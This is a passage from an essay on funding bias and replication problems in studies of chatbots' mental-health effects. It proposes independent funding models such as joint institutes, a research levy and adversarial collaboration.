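Sorting chatbot studies by funder would also be difficult. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used a UK AI Security Institute award to pay for its simulations and Microsoft AI funding to pay for its human ratings, and one of its authors works for Microsoft. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* has two authors with OpenAI funding for other mental health research. One researcher is an author on the Google DeepMind trial, the sycophancy study and the ChatGPT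 deactivation study, and disclosed her Google work in the last two. Such overlaps are normal in a small field, but they make the studies' errors more likely to be related.

A paired comparison would need fewer studies. As Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs, researchers could compare trials that use the same chatbot, comparator and questionnaire but have different funders. At present, hardly any two chatbot trials match that closely.

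### Biases without a company sponsor

Company researchers can fairly object that academics have interests too. An alarming result can bring a professor press coverage, invitations to advise governments and further grants. Some foundations fund AI research because they worry about AI's dangers, so their grants could produce industrial selection in the opposite direction.

The outside trials show some signs of a preference for striking results. Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that the break from AI significantly increased the time people spent socializing. In their results section, the average increase is not significant (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks. The abstract also omits the lack of any effect on mood or general wellbeing.

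Ibrahim and colleagues made design choices that favoured finding a harm, such as using topics in which the user was considering something unwise, like neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement would matter most there. This is a sensible way to look for a danger, but it cannot measure how much harm sycophancy does in ordinary use. Three of the trial's four primary outcomes showed no significant difference between the agreeable and neutral chatbots. The lower social satisfaction in the paper's title was an exploratory measure, and the title's "more effortful" claim comes from a separate experiment with a single conversation. The paper discloses all of this.

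In 2010 the nutrition researchers Mark Cope and David Allison called this problem "white hat bias", the distortion of evidence in the service of a good cause. They found that most papers citing two studies of sugary drinks and weight overstated the results. Allison had received money from the food industry, which is a reason to check their finding but does not make it wrong.

The preference for alarm is far from universal, however. Perlis's team published a result that undercut its own more worrying survey from four months earlier. Academics also publish favourable findings about chatbots. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested the therapy chatbot Therabot with 210 adults. Symptoms improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list. The team had built Therabot at Dartmouth College, so it may have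 been biased towards optimism. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students' loneliness fell slightly faster with a wellbeing app than without it.

In the earlier invented example, one unbiased report of harm raised the probability of harm from 50% to 88%. If academics biased toward alarm turned a third of their reassuring results into alarming ones, they would report harm for 80 of 100 harmful chatbots and 40 of 100 harmless ones. A report of harm would then raise the probability only to 67%, while a report of no harm from them would still lower it from 50% to 25%. Results that go against a researcher's interests therefore deserve extra weight, whether a company finds harm or a worried academic finds none.

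Academic bias is usually easier to correct than company bias. Ibrahim's and Zhao's teams both published their data and code, so a sceptic at OpenAI could reanalyse their results, but outsiders cannot reanalyse OpenAI's usage logs. Academics also compete with one another, and some can build a career on showing that a famous result was wrong. This competition offers less protection against bias if nearly everyone in a field shares the same fear or source of funding.

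### Why company studies are hard to repeat

Companies can withdraw a chatbot before anyone has time to repeat a study of it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, three months after Luettgau and colleagues published their trial of it. Programmers could use some dated versions for longer, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran experiments on one from November 2024 until April 2026. But the model is only part of ChatGPT, and OpenAI can change the rest at any time.

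Companies could solve this by archiving the whole product. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A promise to let researchers use those models would help more. A company could keep every major version, with its instructions and settings, available to approved teams for, say, five years. If an old version is too dangerous to offer to vulnerable people, researchers could still test its replies without participants. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by using a downloadable model, though it was far less capable than the leading chatbots of the time.

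Outsiders also can't randomize features inside the live product. They can instruct a model to flatter people, as Ibrahim's team did, but that flattery may differ from ChatGPT's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals routinely let companies publish experiments on users that no ethics board approved. Academics need that approval, so they cannot ethically repeat some of those experiments even if they have the money.

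A company could remove much of this obstacle by giving a university several thousand research accounts whose memory, tone and reminder settings the university can change. The university would recruit volunteers, get their consent and assign the settings at random. The company would not need to know which volunteer had which settings, and it would have less opportunity to influence the result.

The shortage of heavy users is harder to overcome. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of UK adults, 4% used AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, so researchers would have to screen about 12,500 adults to find 500 such users. Zhao's team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 1,250 who qualified. Among other things, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. A company could invite a random sample of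 its heaviest users to volunteer and put only those who agree in touch with a university.

Universities could also pool their participants under a shared protocol. The six-month trial outlined earlier needs 3,140 people to finish it, or 314 at each of ten universities. Shared measures would also make results easier to compare. Kirk's and Zhao's teams both used versions of the same loneliness questionnaire, but Kirk's team combined the answers with other measures into broader scores, so readers cannot compare the two results directly.

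### Government and industry money in one institute

All of these remedies cost money, and the companies have most of it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US government grants for research on misinformation came to $267 million over four years. At that rate, Meta spends the four-year grant total in a little over two days. Most of Meta's research budget does not go to studying harm, but even a tiny share of it would exceed what universities can raise. The practical question is how to use company money without giving companies control over the research.

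The Health Effects Institute has used industry money to fund independent research on air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry each provide about half of its core funding. Independent scientists choose the projects, and a separate committee reviews the finished work.

Its best-known test concerned the Six Cities study. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that the death rate, adjusted for smoking and other factors, was 26% higher in the most polluted of six US cities than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the data, but Harvard had promised participants confidentiality.

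Harvard let the institute, which received money from carmakers, organise a reanalysis instead. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked the data against the original records and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 the team put the difference in death rates at 28%, almost the same as the independent scientists' original figure. It also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education.

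The model has weaknesses. The reanalysis appeared seven years after the original article, longer than any chatbot version is likely to last. It also did not end the political dispute, and some members of Congress kept demanding the raw data for two decades. Joint funding works best when the two funders have different interests, and a government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals may do little to offset those companies' influence on the research.

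### A levy on drug promotion

Italy requires drug companies to help fund independent research. Under a 2003 law, they must pay 5% of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors. Half of the money helps pay for drugs for rare diseases, and much of the rest supports independent research selected by the Italian Medicines Agency. In its first three years, the research programme approved about 150 studies at a cost of roughly €78 million.

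The levy can pay for research that companies have little reason to do. One such trial, Short-HER, tested whether nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab worked as well as the usual year. A positive result would have cut sales of an expensive drug. The trial, which included 1,254 women, did not show that nine weeks worked as well, although the shorter course caused fewer heart problems.

That result is reassuring about the agency's independence, because the agency also helps to control public drug spending and would have benefited from the opposite answer. But the trial took about a decade from its first patient to publication, and the agency has not invited new proposals every year. A levy guarantees income, but administrators still have to spend the money promptly and fairly.

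A similar charge on chatbots could be very small. One cent a year per weekly user would raise more than $10 million from OpenAI alone, over five times its first mental health grant programme. If a public panel awarded the money, a company could not use it to reward friendly researchers or withdraw it after a bad result.

### Opponents who agree on a design

Researchers with independent funding can still be biased by their own beliefs. Adversarial collaboration can help with this. Researchers who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each of their views. A neutral colleague often settles disputes.

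The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it to study whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party, and published a joint answer in 2023. Among the unhappiest fifth of people, happiness levelled off at around $100,000, and for most others it kept rising. Both sides had been partly right, because the 2010 questions had mainly distinguished degrees of unhappiness.

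Other collaborations have been less conclusive. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions and what to measure in an experiment with 256 people, and neutral laboratories collected the data. The results, published in full in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, and they disagreed about how much a failed prediction mattered.

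A chatbot company and one of its critics could start by retesting the effects of a break from ChatGPT, because the existing result is both important and uncertain. The critic might insist on heavy users and a six-month follow-up, while the company might ask for equal payments and a question about what participants expected to happen. They would also have to agree on the number of participants. With 4,100 people, they could probably detect an effect half as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found, and they could agree before the study began whether an effect that small would matter.
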